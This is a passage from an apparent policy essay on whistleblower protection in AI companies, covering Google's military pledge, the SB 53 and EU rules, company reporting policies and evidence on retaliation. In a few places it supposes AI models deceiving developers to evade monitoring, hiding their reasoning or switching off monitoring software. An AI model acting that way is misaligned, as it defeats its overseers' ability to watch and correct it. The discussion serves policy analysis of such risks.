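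At first Google defended the work as non-offensive. On 1 June the head of its cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles, which included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

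The principles affected Google's decisions for a while. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway. In March 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise on its use of AI. It dissolved the council just over a week later, after staff objected to one of the members, which left management as the only judge of whether Google was following the principles.

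In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, defended the change by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should be ahead. Their argument had some merit, since the war in Ukraine had changed many people's minds about whether engineers should help democratic armies. But the staff who had won the pledge had no way to enforce it.

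Their bargaining position had probably also weakened. Hirschman argued that critics have influence when they can credibly threaten to leave, and by 2025 an AI researcher who objected to military work had fewer potential employers. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. That April, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices. The cases are not equivalent, since the 2018 protesters had mostly signed letters, but Google was less anxious to placate its staff than in 2018.

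### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI tried to keep rival companies from undercutting one another. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together". The employees wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

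The open letter asked the companies to act jointly, without waiting for a government. In the example of the two racing companies, a firm that refuses alone loses the business to its rival, but if both refuse, the customer has to accept the limits or find a weaker supplier. The plan's weakness is that each company still does better by defecting. Nearly 1,000 employees eventually signed, but both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

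OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He thus accepted the employees' principles while taking the contract. After critics called the wording loose, he conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company revised the terms. It is unclear why the Pentagon would grant OpenAI limits that it had refused Anthropic. OpenAI's terms may have been weaker, or the Pentagon may have objected mainly to a supplier that insisted on deciding what the limits meant. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing how the military uses the models.

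Reports of negotiations do not show whether Google would insist on either limit. Its employees were also in a worse position than two years earlier, when they could have quoted the company's published pledge against building weapons.

### A test for endorsement

A company that agrees with a critic may give up a lot or very little. Four questions help to show whether the agreement changes anything or only ends a short period of embarrassment.

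1. Has the institution promised something by a date, so that outsiders can tell if it fails?
2. Has it given up money, time or an advantage that it would otherwise have kept?
3. Can someone it does not control check that it did what it promised?
4. Does the commitment survive once the press and the staff have moved on?

| Case | Date | Cost | Outside check | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on Maven, 2018 | Contract to end in 2019 | The contract, and perhaps a larger bid | None that lasted | Pledge removed after almost seven years |
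| OpenAI on military limits, 2026 | Contract terms, later revised | None visible, since it won the work | Little, because military use is secret | Too early to tell |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | Small | None | Both still supported pacing in November |
| OpenAI on the Axios report, November 2026 | None | Possible slower releases | None mentioned | Too early to tell |
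| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No pretraining before January | At least six weeks, and over 100 staff moved | Possible, through METR's access | Too early to tell |

OpenAI agreed with the safety researchers it had dismissed in September, but its memo to staff set no date for acting on their recommendations, so its agreement would look weak when judged by the same questions.

Google's response to the Maven protests did well on date and cost but eventually failed. Google deleted its principles when they had become expensive and the protesters had lost much of their influence. This is another example of the commitment problem, since a company that writes its own principles can delete them. Amodei seems to accept that the remedy is outside enforcement, because he wants a law that would let the government block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

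Until such a law exists, Anthropic decides for itself whether the delay has achieved its purpose. Amodei has said the company will extend it if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January, but he has not said what would count as satisfactory. METR can already see the company's work much as an employee would. If Anthropic gave METR the standard in writing before training starts and let it publish whether the company met that standard, outsiders would have much more than Amodei's word that the six-week delay had achieved its purpose.

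## Laws and company policies on speaking out

Google could drop its pledge on weapons because the pledge was self-imposed. Insiders are safer relying on protection that their employer cannot withdraw, such as a statute, a constitutional right or an enforceable contract. By December 2026, some such protection existed in California, the European Union and most of the US public service. These rules mainly protect people who report concerns to a manager or an official, and few protect people who speak publicly.

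| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | AI company staff who deal with the risk of serious incidents | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself | Managers, the state Attorney General, federal authorities | In force since January 2026 |
| Whistleblower Directive, EU | Workers, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Employers, authorities and sometimes the public | In force through national laws |
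| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, US | Current and former AI workers, including contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, failure to respond to a serious danger | Managers, regulators, Congress | Bill, pending |
| Whistleblower Protection Act, US | Most federal civilian employees | Illegality, gross mismanagement, a serious danger | Anyone, unless the information is secret by law | In force since 1989 |
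| Military Whistleblower Protection Act, US | Members of the armed forces | Much the same | Chain of command, inspectors general, Congress | In force since 1988 |

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and only OpenAI as also meeting the revenue threshold. The list has probably grown since, but companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so employees may struggle to find out whether the law covers their employer.

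The strongest rights belong to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), injuries caused by a model that is out of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A researcher who tests models for deception is clearly covered, but a security engineer might not be. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover a large share of a company's staff if read broadly, or only part of the safety team if read narrowly, and that a court may have to decide between the two. Until a court does, some employees can't be sure whether they are covered.

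Contractors have no such rights, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Lawmakers excluded them in late amendments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One argument for covering only a narrow group is that people who work on serious incidents can best judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

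If an engineer reports that they believe a model has a 1% chance of helping someone release a toxin that kills 1,000 people, the report could qualify if a court considers 1% a material risk. A report that a model's bad medical advice killed 500 people in 500 separate conversations would not qualify, because there is no single incident and the harm fits none of the three routes. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however large.

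A covered employee may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem. The press and outside evaluators are not on the list. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must update the reporter monthly and share reports and responses with its officers and directors quarterly, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. This partly provides the channel to the board that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. But the law does not forbid a company to work out who sent a report, which may be easy if only a few dozen people can use the channel. Employees need only good faith to use the channel,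 but the law protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe in the danger. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded fear could therefore be identified and fired, with no claim under this law.

The rules on evidence address pretext. An employee must first show that reporting was probably a contributing factor in the penalty. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway for legitimate reasons. In the earlier example where fair managers dismissed 10% of critics, the timing of a dismissal left a 43% chance that it was retaliation, so an employee with only that evidence would probably fail the first test. An email in which the manager complained about the report might be enough to pass it, and the company would then need much stronger evidence than a vague claim that the employee broke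 its policies.

Courts can also order temporary relief while a case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant it. California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with revenue of $500 million, though a successful lawsuit could cost far more.

Staff outside the covered group can still use California's older whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a breach of law to a manager or the government. This protection may matter more than the clause on catastrophe, because SB 53 created new legal duties whose breach employees can report. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a large company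 promises to monitor its models during tests and doesn't, any employee who reasonably believes so is protected in telling the Attorney General. A company can reduce the risk of such reports by promising less, which gives it a reason to keep its framework vague.

California's law has two exceptions that matter for military work. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An engineer worried about how the Pentagon will use a model may therefore have little protection in California.

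Nobody outside the state government knows how often employees have used the law. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual, anonymised summary of their reports. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections look inadequate as written, but that the state could do much to repair them by the way it interprets the law.

In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law with whistleblower protections that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's anonymous reporting channel includes monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires both, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as an improvement on California's. New York's frontier AI law has no whistleblower clause, but the state's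 general employment law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is in danger.

### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It covers contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, as well as relatives who could face retaliation in their own jobs. The protection for relatives matters in AI, where couples often work in the same industry.

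The Directive did not automatically cover the AI Act at first. In late November 2025 the European Commission opened a reporting tool for people professionally connected to AI providers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It warned users that "currently, there is no legal protection" if an employer punished them for breaching a confidentiality agreement (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*). Some reports were already protected under other rules, such as those on product safety and privacy (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). Other insiders had to rely on their reports staying confidential until the Directive's protection began on 2 August 2026.

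The tool belongs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It is the only one of the office's three complaint routes that accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, states within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

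The European Commission can now act on a report. Since August it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

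The Directive also protects some public disclosures, which no American law does for AI company staff. Insiders may go public if they have reported to an authority and it has not acted properly within three months, or six in some cases. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an authority would ignore the report or expose them to retaliation. The exception for imminent danger is likely to matter most, because a company may release a new model during the three-month wait.

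Protection still requires a suspected breach of EU law, but the AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a known danger may itself be a breach. The employee's location is a bigger obstacle, because EU member states implement the Directive through national law. An engineer working in California for a California company could send the AI Office a report but would probably struggle to rely on European employment protection afterwards.

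### Proposals in the US Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover far more people than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any employer, with no threshold for computing power. They could report a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could also report weak security that might let someone steal advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about spies at OpenAI would probably have fitted that last category.

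The bill would protect workers who report concerns to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, supervisors or colleagues with power to act. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and, if the department had not decided within 180 days, could seek a jury trial in federal court. Workers who won would get their jobs back and double back pay. No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into private arbitration first. Like SB 53, the bill does not mention the press or outside evaluators.

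*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that federal employees have worked for decades under the same standard that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to happen first. It supports the bill but says some pressures on insiders would remain. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had backed the bill.

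Despite this support, the bill has not become law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last checked on 5 June 2026, shows no movement since the bill was referred to committee. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but it is unclear whether either version contains the whistleblower text. The defence bill was still pending on 17 November (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*).

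Another proposal could leave some insiders worse off. The draft Great American AI Act would bar retaliation against employees and contractors who report breaches of federal AI law, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Lori Trahan's office. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects the override to affect California's SB 53 more than most laws, and notes that the draft lacks SB 53's anonymous channel and its duty to tell staff their rights. If the override covered SB 53's whistleblower clauses, a Californian tester who found a lawful but catastrophic danger would lose the right to report it.

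### Public servants

Unlike AI company staff, US federal civilian employees have a right under the Whistleblower Protection Act to tell anyone, including reporters, about what they reasonably believe is a breach of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The right does not apply if a statute prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for defence or foreign affairs.

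Two federal employees who spoke to reporters in 2003 won their cases, but only after many years. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told The Washington Post that too few officers were on duty to keep parks and roads safe. The government dismissed her, and she won her job back in 2011. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights. The Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because the exception to whistleblower protection that the government cited requires a statute, and only an agency regulation had made the information secret. The board that hears such cases could not decide appeals between 2017 and 2022 because it had too few members.

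The act excludes intelligence agencies and posts that the president exempts as policy-making. A January 2025 executive order revived a plan to move career officials into such posts, and the government expected to move about 50,000. The act also gives little help to officials who merely disagree with a lawful policy.

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act gives service members a narrower right. It protects disclosures on similar subjects, but only to certain recipients, mainly the chain of command, inspectors general, investigators and members of Congress. It does not cover statements to reporters or conference audiences. Service members who suffer retaliation can complain to an inspector general and ask a board to correct their records, but they cannot get a jury trial.

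If a concern involves classified information, most of the remaining ways to raise it are unavailable. An intelligence employee with an urgent concern can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and from there it can go to the intelligence committees of Congress. Giving the same information to a newspaper can be a crime under the Espionage Act, even if the programme is dangerous and every internal channel has failed. Each offence carries up to ten years in prison, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence.

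Government employees can also appeal to the First Amendment, which restricts only the government and so doesn't protect staff at private companies from their employers. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court sided with a teacher whose school had dismissed him for a letter to a newspaper about its spending. The Court weighed his interest as a citizen in discussing a public matter against his employer's interest in running an efficient service.

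In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor, had written a memo to his superiors questioning the evidence behind a search warrant, and said they punished him for it. The ruling removed much of the constitutional protection for the employees who know most about a problem. An official whose job is to test AI has no such protection for a test report, while a colleague in accounting who writes to a newspaper about the same system might have some. Congress partly offset this for federal civilian employees in 2012 by extending the Whistleblower Protection Act to reports made in the normal course of work.

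Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 covers civil servants, service members and contractors. They must normally report internally first, but may go to the press if the investigation was inadequate or took too long, the disclosure serves the public interest, and they reveal no more than necessary. The act might have given Colleen Taylor, who told her superiors that the Robodebt scheme was fraudulent, a route to the press. But it does not protect complaints that are only about policy, nor does it protect public disclosures of intelligence or sensitive defence information. In 2024 a court sentenced David McBride, a former army lawyer who had given journalists classified documents about the war in Afghanistan, to five years and eight months in prison.

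### What companies promise

Company policies matter most in situations the law doesn't cover, but they mostly don't cover those situations either. OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that it had set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" that March, and that its handbook banned retaliation and let staff report to any government agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024) published a letter asking how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, what came of them, and whether anyone who used it had faced a penalty. Another question was whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if they conflicted, which was urgent because OpenAI's exit agreements had recently put departing critics' equity at risk.

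The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, allowed staff to anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. Reports about that executive could go to the board. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. The company has since revised the policy. Google and Meta rely mainly on general codes of conduct, which cover harassment, bribery and accounting as well as AI. xAI's August 2025 risk framework contained one sentence on raising concerns, which dealt with reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

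| Company and document | Who receives reports | Who investigates | Outside evaluators and the press | Publishing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, handbook and hotline, 2024 | Managers, the hotline, government agencies | The company | Neither among the promises described to senators | No figures in its description |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 | A senior executive, or the board | The company | Public safety concerns safe from non-disparagement clauses; no rule on staff contact with evaluators | Summaries to the board only |
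| Google, including Google DeepMind, code of conduct | Managers, human resources, an ethics helpline | The company | Press contact on the company's behalf needs approval | No commitment |
| Meta, code of conduct | Managers, human resources, a whistleblower line | The company | Press contact on the company's behalf needs approval | No commitment |
| xAI, risk framework, August 2025 | Government agencies, for imminent threats | Not stated | Not covered | No commitment |

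The last column matters most for outsiders. A company could report that its hotline received 40 safety concerns in a year, that it confirmed 12 and fixed 10, and that 38 of the 40 people who raised them still worked there a year later. Those figures would reveal no trade secrets, and staff could compare them with what they see at work. Without them, outsiders can't tell a channel that works from one that nobody trusts.

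Employees gain some protection when their company lists on a stock market, though this protection has little to do with safety policy. US law requires a listed company's audit committee to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, and protects staff who report that the company has deceived shareholders. Anthropic has been subject to these rules since it listed in November 2026. An employee who believes the company misled investors about the danger of its models may have a stronger claim than one who believes only that the models are dangerous.

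### Four cases

Suppose a serving US colonel tells a conference in London that a drone attacked its own operator in a simulation. The military act does not protect him, because a conference audience is not on its list of recipients. Under *Garcetti*, he has no constitutional protection because he is speaking as part of his job, and courts give the armed forces unusual freedom to restrict speech in any case. If the test was classified, he may have committed a crime. He would have been protected if he had told an inspector general the same thing and reasonably believed that it showed a serious danger in a particular system. The Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a civilian test director who gave the same talk, if the information was not legally secret and revealed a specific danger.

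The second case is a company researcher in California who messages an outside evaluator about a model that hides its reasoning. SB 53, the older state law and the federal bill all protect reports to officials and managers, but not to an independent evaluator. Even the EU Directive fits poorly, since a private message is not a public disclosure and an evaluator is not an authority. The researcher has to rely on whatever permission the company gave, and OpenAI and the staff it dismissed in September disagree about what that permission was. The White House accord on outside evaluators gives staff no rights they could enforce, and President Trump called its promises only "morally binding", as Koch and two co-writers noted.

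Oddly, the researcher has some protection when telling a state official who may not understand the problem, but none when telling an expert who would. If the researcher had also raised the danger with a manager, that report might be protected, and the company would have to justify a later dismissal in court. A genuine breach of confidentiality would still be a good defence.

In the third case, a researcher resigns from an AI company and posts that the industry is gambling with people's lives. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill covers the post, because it is addressed to the public and identifies no particular danger. The researcher is still fairly safe, since the company no longer pays them and a general opinion reveals no secrets. The main threat is a contract they may have signed. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General, but it allows a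 promise never to criticise the company in public. A researcher who made such a promise in exchange for equity could rely only on general contract law or on the company deciding not to enforce it.

Suppose an engineer tells her manager that a new model has switched off its monitoring software. Reporting internally is the safest course for the institution, but whether the law protects her depends on details she may not know. If she works on a product team and is not a covered employee, California law protects her if she reasonably believes the company has broken the law, for example by ignoring its published safety framework. Otherwise she has no whistleblower protection under state law, even though she told nobody outside the company. A covered colleague could report the same event as a sign of catastrophic danger. The federal bill would protect both if they reasonably believed the company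 was failing to respond to a serious danger.

A federal civilian employee or a soldier who reported a serious danger to a superior would already have protection. That protection is hard to enforce, because a commander who wants to end someone's career can write a lukewarm evaluation.

### The case against wider protection

Wider protection would mean more disclosures, and some could give attackers useful details. California's lawmakers exempted employees' reports from public records requests on the grounds that the contents could threaten public safety. Every official who receives such a report is also another target for spies. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes a critic who complained that lawmakers had "winnowed down" the people and threats the law covers, but it also describes safety groups that worry about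 forcing too much transparency on companies.

Another objection is that a law protecting any worker who reasonably fears a serious danger will attract mistaken reports. Some workers may file reports because they expect to lose their jobs for poor performance. After a report, the company must meet a high standard of proof to dismiss the worker, so a cautious manager may keep a bad employee. This is unfair to colleagues, and it could be dangerous if the employee is careless with secrets.

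Supporters can reply that most proposals would cover more people and dangers without expanding who can receive protected reports. Including contractors in SB 53 or lowering its threshold from 50 deaths to one would not extend protection to reports made to newspapers. Mistaken reports also take little work to check if they go to the right office. If a wider law produced 100 extra reports a year and each took an official 80 hours, the total would be 8,000 hours, or the work of about five people. Workers also could not count on a report to save their jobs, because SB 53 lets a company discipline or dismiss someone for unrelated conduct even while a court order protects them from retaliation.

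This reply is much weaker for disclosures to the press, which nobody can take back. Even Ganz and Koch do not ask for a right to go to the press in the US. As a compromise, the European and Australian rules give officials the first chance to act and let insiders speak publicly mainly when officials fail. This depends on officials who can understand a technical report and act on it. The AI Office has the power to act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a dangerous model breaks no law. A covered employee there could therefore follow every rule and keep her job, and the company could still release the model.

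## Surveys and workplace records on retaliation and later reporting

A law against retaliation changes little if employees still expect to lose their jobs for using it. Finding out how often employees who use it do lose their jobs requires samples larger than a few dozen famous disputes. Most of the larger samples come from accounting fraud, factories, hospitals and aviation, and researchers have only begun to survey the staff of AI companies.

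### How often people who report suffer for it

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) traced who exposed each reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. Employees exposed 19%, auditors 14% and the SEC 6%. The 2010 journal version lowered the combined share for employees, the media and industry regulators from 49% to 43%, but still found that people outside the usual system of corporate oversight detected much of the fraud.

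The three economists also found that 82% of the employees who gave their names said the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or sharply changed their duties. The sample contained just over 200 frauds, so this percentage describes a few dozen people at most. It also leaves out employees who stayed anonymous, who may have fared better.

The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed civil servants in 1992 and 2010. About 42,000 answered the 2010 survey, and 11% said they had seen wrongdoing in the past year, down from 18% in 1992. In both years, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats.

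Surveys of private employers give less stable results. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, reported that 79% of US employees who had reported misconduct in 2020 said they suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017 and about 20% in 2013. Changes in who answered, or in what they counted as retaliation, are a likelier explanation for much of this rise than a fourfold increase in retaliation. The share of witnesses who reported misconduct also rose, from 69% in 2017 to 86% in 2020, which is hard to explain if retaliation had soared and fear of it keeps people quiet. Sussek, citing the survey's 2021 edition, lists shunning, verbal abuse and poor performance reviews among the consequences whistleblowers can face.

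| Survey or study | Whom it counts | What they said happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large frauds | Dismissal, forced resignation or sharply changed duties | 82% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Federal staff who thought others had identified them | Reprisals or threats | About 33% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020 | US employees who reported any misconduct | Any retaliation, mild or severe | 79% |

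All three rely on the accounts of people who reported, and none can separate retaliation from a deserved penalty. The federal figure is the best guide to the risk of retaliation after an ordinary internal report, because the Board surveyed staff at random rather than starting from scandals. An engineer who reports a faulty safety test to a manager is more like those civil servants than like someone who exposes fraud in the newspapers. But federal employees have unusually strong job protection, so the risk at a private company could be higher.

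The Board also asked employees what would matter most in deciding whether to report. Saving lives mattered more than punishment or reward, and whether the agency would act on the report mattered more than how it would treat the person reporting. These two concerns correspond to the value of a better outcome and the chance of getting one in the earlier inequality for the insider's decision. People may give nobler reasons in a survey than they act on, but the answers suggest that many employees won't report to an institution that ignores reports, even if it protects the people who make them.

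### Lowering the cost of dismissal

Asking people whether fear silences them is a weak test, since many may not know or may not want to say. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) instead used changes in unemployment insurance, which affect how much retaliation costs workers and which individual employers do not control. A journal published the study in 2021.

In a hypothetical example, a factory worker earns $800 a week and would need 20 weeks to find another job. With an unemployment benefit of $300 a week, dismissal would cost the worker $10,000. If the state raises the benefit to $400, the loss falls to $8,000. A worker who sees a 30% chance of being dismissed for complaining then faces an expected loss of $2,400 instead of $3,000. A worker who was close to complaining may now do so, even though the machine is just as dangerous and the manager just as vindictive.

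US states set their own unemployment benefits and raise them at different times. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that complaints to the safety regulator rose after large increases in benefits, as would be expected if fear of losing a job keeps workers quiet. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid.

The effect of higher benefits was concentrated at firms where retaliation was more likely, those with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This makes it less likely that the effect came from other worker-friendly policies that states raising benefits may also have had, such as publicising the right to complain. A publicity campaign should have raised complaints at well-run firms too.

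This is some of the best evidence that how much people expect to lose through retaliation affects how many hazards they report. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect among AI researchers. A benefit of a few hundred dollars a week is trivial beside the median pay of an Anthropic engineer, about $10,700 a week by the self-reported figure given earlier. For such employees, the nearest equivalent is a rule that protects their equity, such as OpenAI's promise in May 2024 not to cancel the vested shares of people who left. If OpenAI published how many concerns its staff raised in the year before and the year after the promise, researchers could attempt a similar comparison, though the scandal that led to the promise would also have affected reporting.

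Rewards can offset what whistleblowers lose. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* (Dey) describes a study of people who reported under the False Claims Act, a US law that gives them a share of what the government recovers from fraud. They bore substantial financial costs, especially the rank-and-file employees, and could expect to receive about $140,000, which is three months' pay for the Anthropic engineer.

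Dyck and colleagues found that rewarding whistleblowers from the money the government recovers exposed more frauds without producing more frivolous lawsuits. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where these rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in industries where they are not. A warning that prevents an AI accident leaves no money to recover, so a reward for it would have to come from fines for breaking a safety rule or from a separate fund.

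### Hotlines and lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms whose employees reported more later had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid less when they did have them. This is evidence against reading a busy hotline as a sign of a badly run company, as a manager might.

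Firms with busy hotlines had modestly fewer lawsuits than similar firms with quiet ones. JD Supra, a legal news site, put the difference at 6.9% fewer pending material lawsuits over the following three years.

One explanation is that managers hear about harassment, theft or false accounts early and deal with them before anyone sues. Another is that good managers both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, in which case a new hotline at a badly run firm would achieve little. Firms that actively monitored their reports had even fewer lawsuits, which fits both explanations. The analysis may still be right, but the records came from NAVEX, the largest seller of these systems, which had an interest in the result and has publicised the findings widely.

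Welch reports in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting* that heavier hotline use was associated with fewer whistleblower reports to regulators. Companies that want to avoid leaks should welcome this, but the public benefits only if the companies fixed the reported problems. Outside reports could also fall because internal channels keep concerns circulating until employees give up.

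The result is also hard to apply to AI because Stubben and Welch measured harm by what it cost the firm. Most reports of theft or harassment concern harm that could lead to a lawsuit, but an AI company could release a model that makes cyberattacks easier for strangers and never pay for the damage. Its hotline could therefore fail at its most important task, catching such dangers, without the company's legal bills rising.

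Some hotlines exist mainly for show. Soltes reports in *The Difficulty of Being Good* that the US Justice Department hired a specialist to judge whether companies' compliance programmes work in practice. Soltes also found that little was known about hotlines beyond anecdotes.

### When few reports are a bad sign

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected better hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. She surveyed the staff of eight hospital units about how well their teams worked, while medical investigators counted drug errors over six months. The counts varied about tenfold. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that units with better teamwork and more supportive nurse managers had higher error rates.

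She suspected that the good teams were more willing to talk about errors, so investigators heard about more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor her survey results, then observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff could discuss mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error counts. In the more closed units, nurses feared blame and kept errors to themselves.

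Eight units are a very small sample, and Edmondson could not observe errors that nobody revealed. But her explanation shows why a simple count of reports can mislead. Suppose one AI laboratory has 50 serious faults in a year and its staff report 80% of them, while another has 100 and its staff report 10%. The safer laboratory records 40 faults and the more dangerous one records 10. A regulator that penalised high counts would punish the safer laboratory and give both a reason to discourage reports.

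A company can estimate what share of faults its staff report by comparing their reports with the results of an independent search. Suppose outside evaluators find 20 faults without seeing the internal reports, and staff had already reported 12 of them. The staff's reporting rate is then roughly 60%, so 60 internal reports would imply about 100 faults in all. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. The method assumes that the two groups search independently. If both tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, the true number is higher than the estimate. Even so, the overlap would be a better measure of a company's openness than the number of internal reports.

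### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

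The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, which has no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of an unsafe event or condition.
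2. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying facts, and return a dated slip that proves the person reported.
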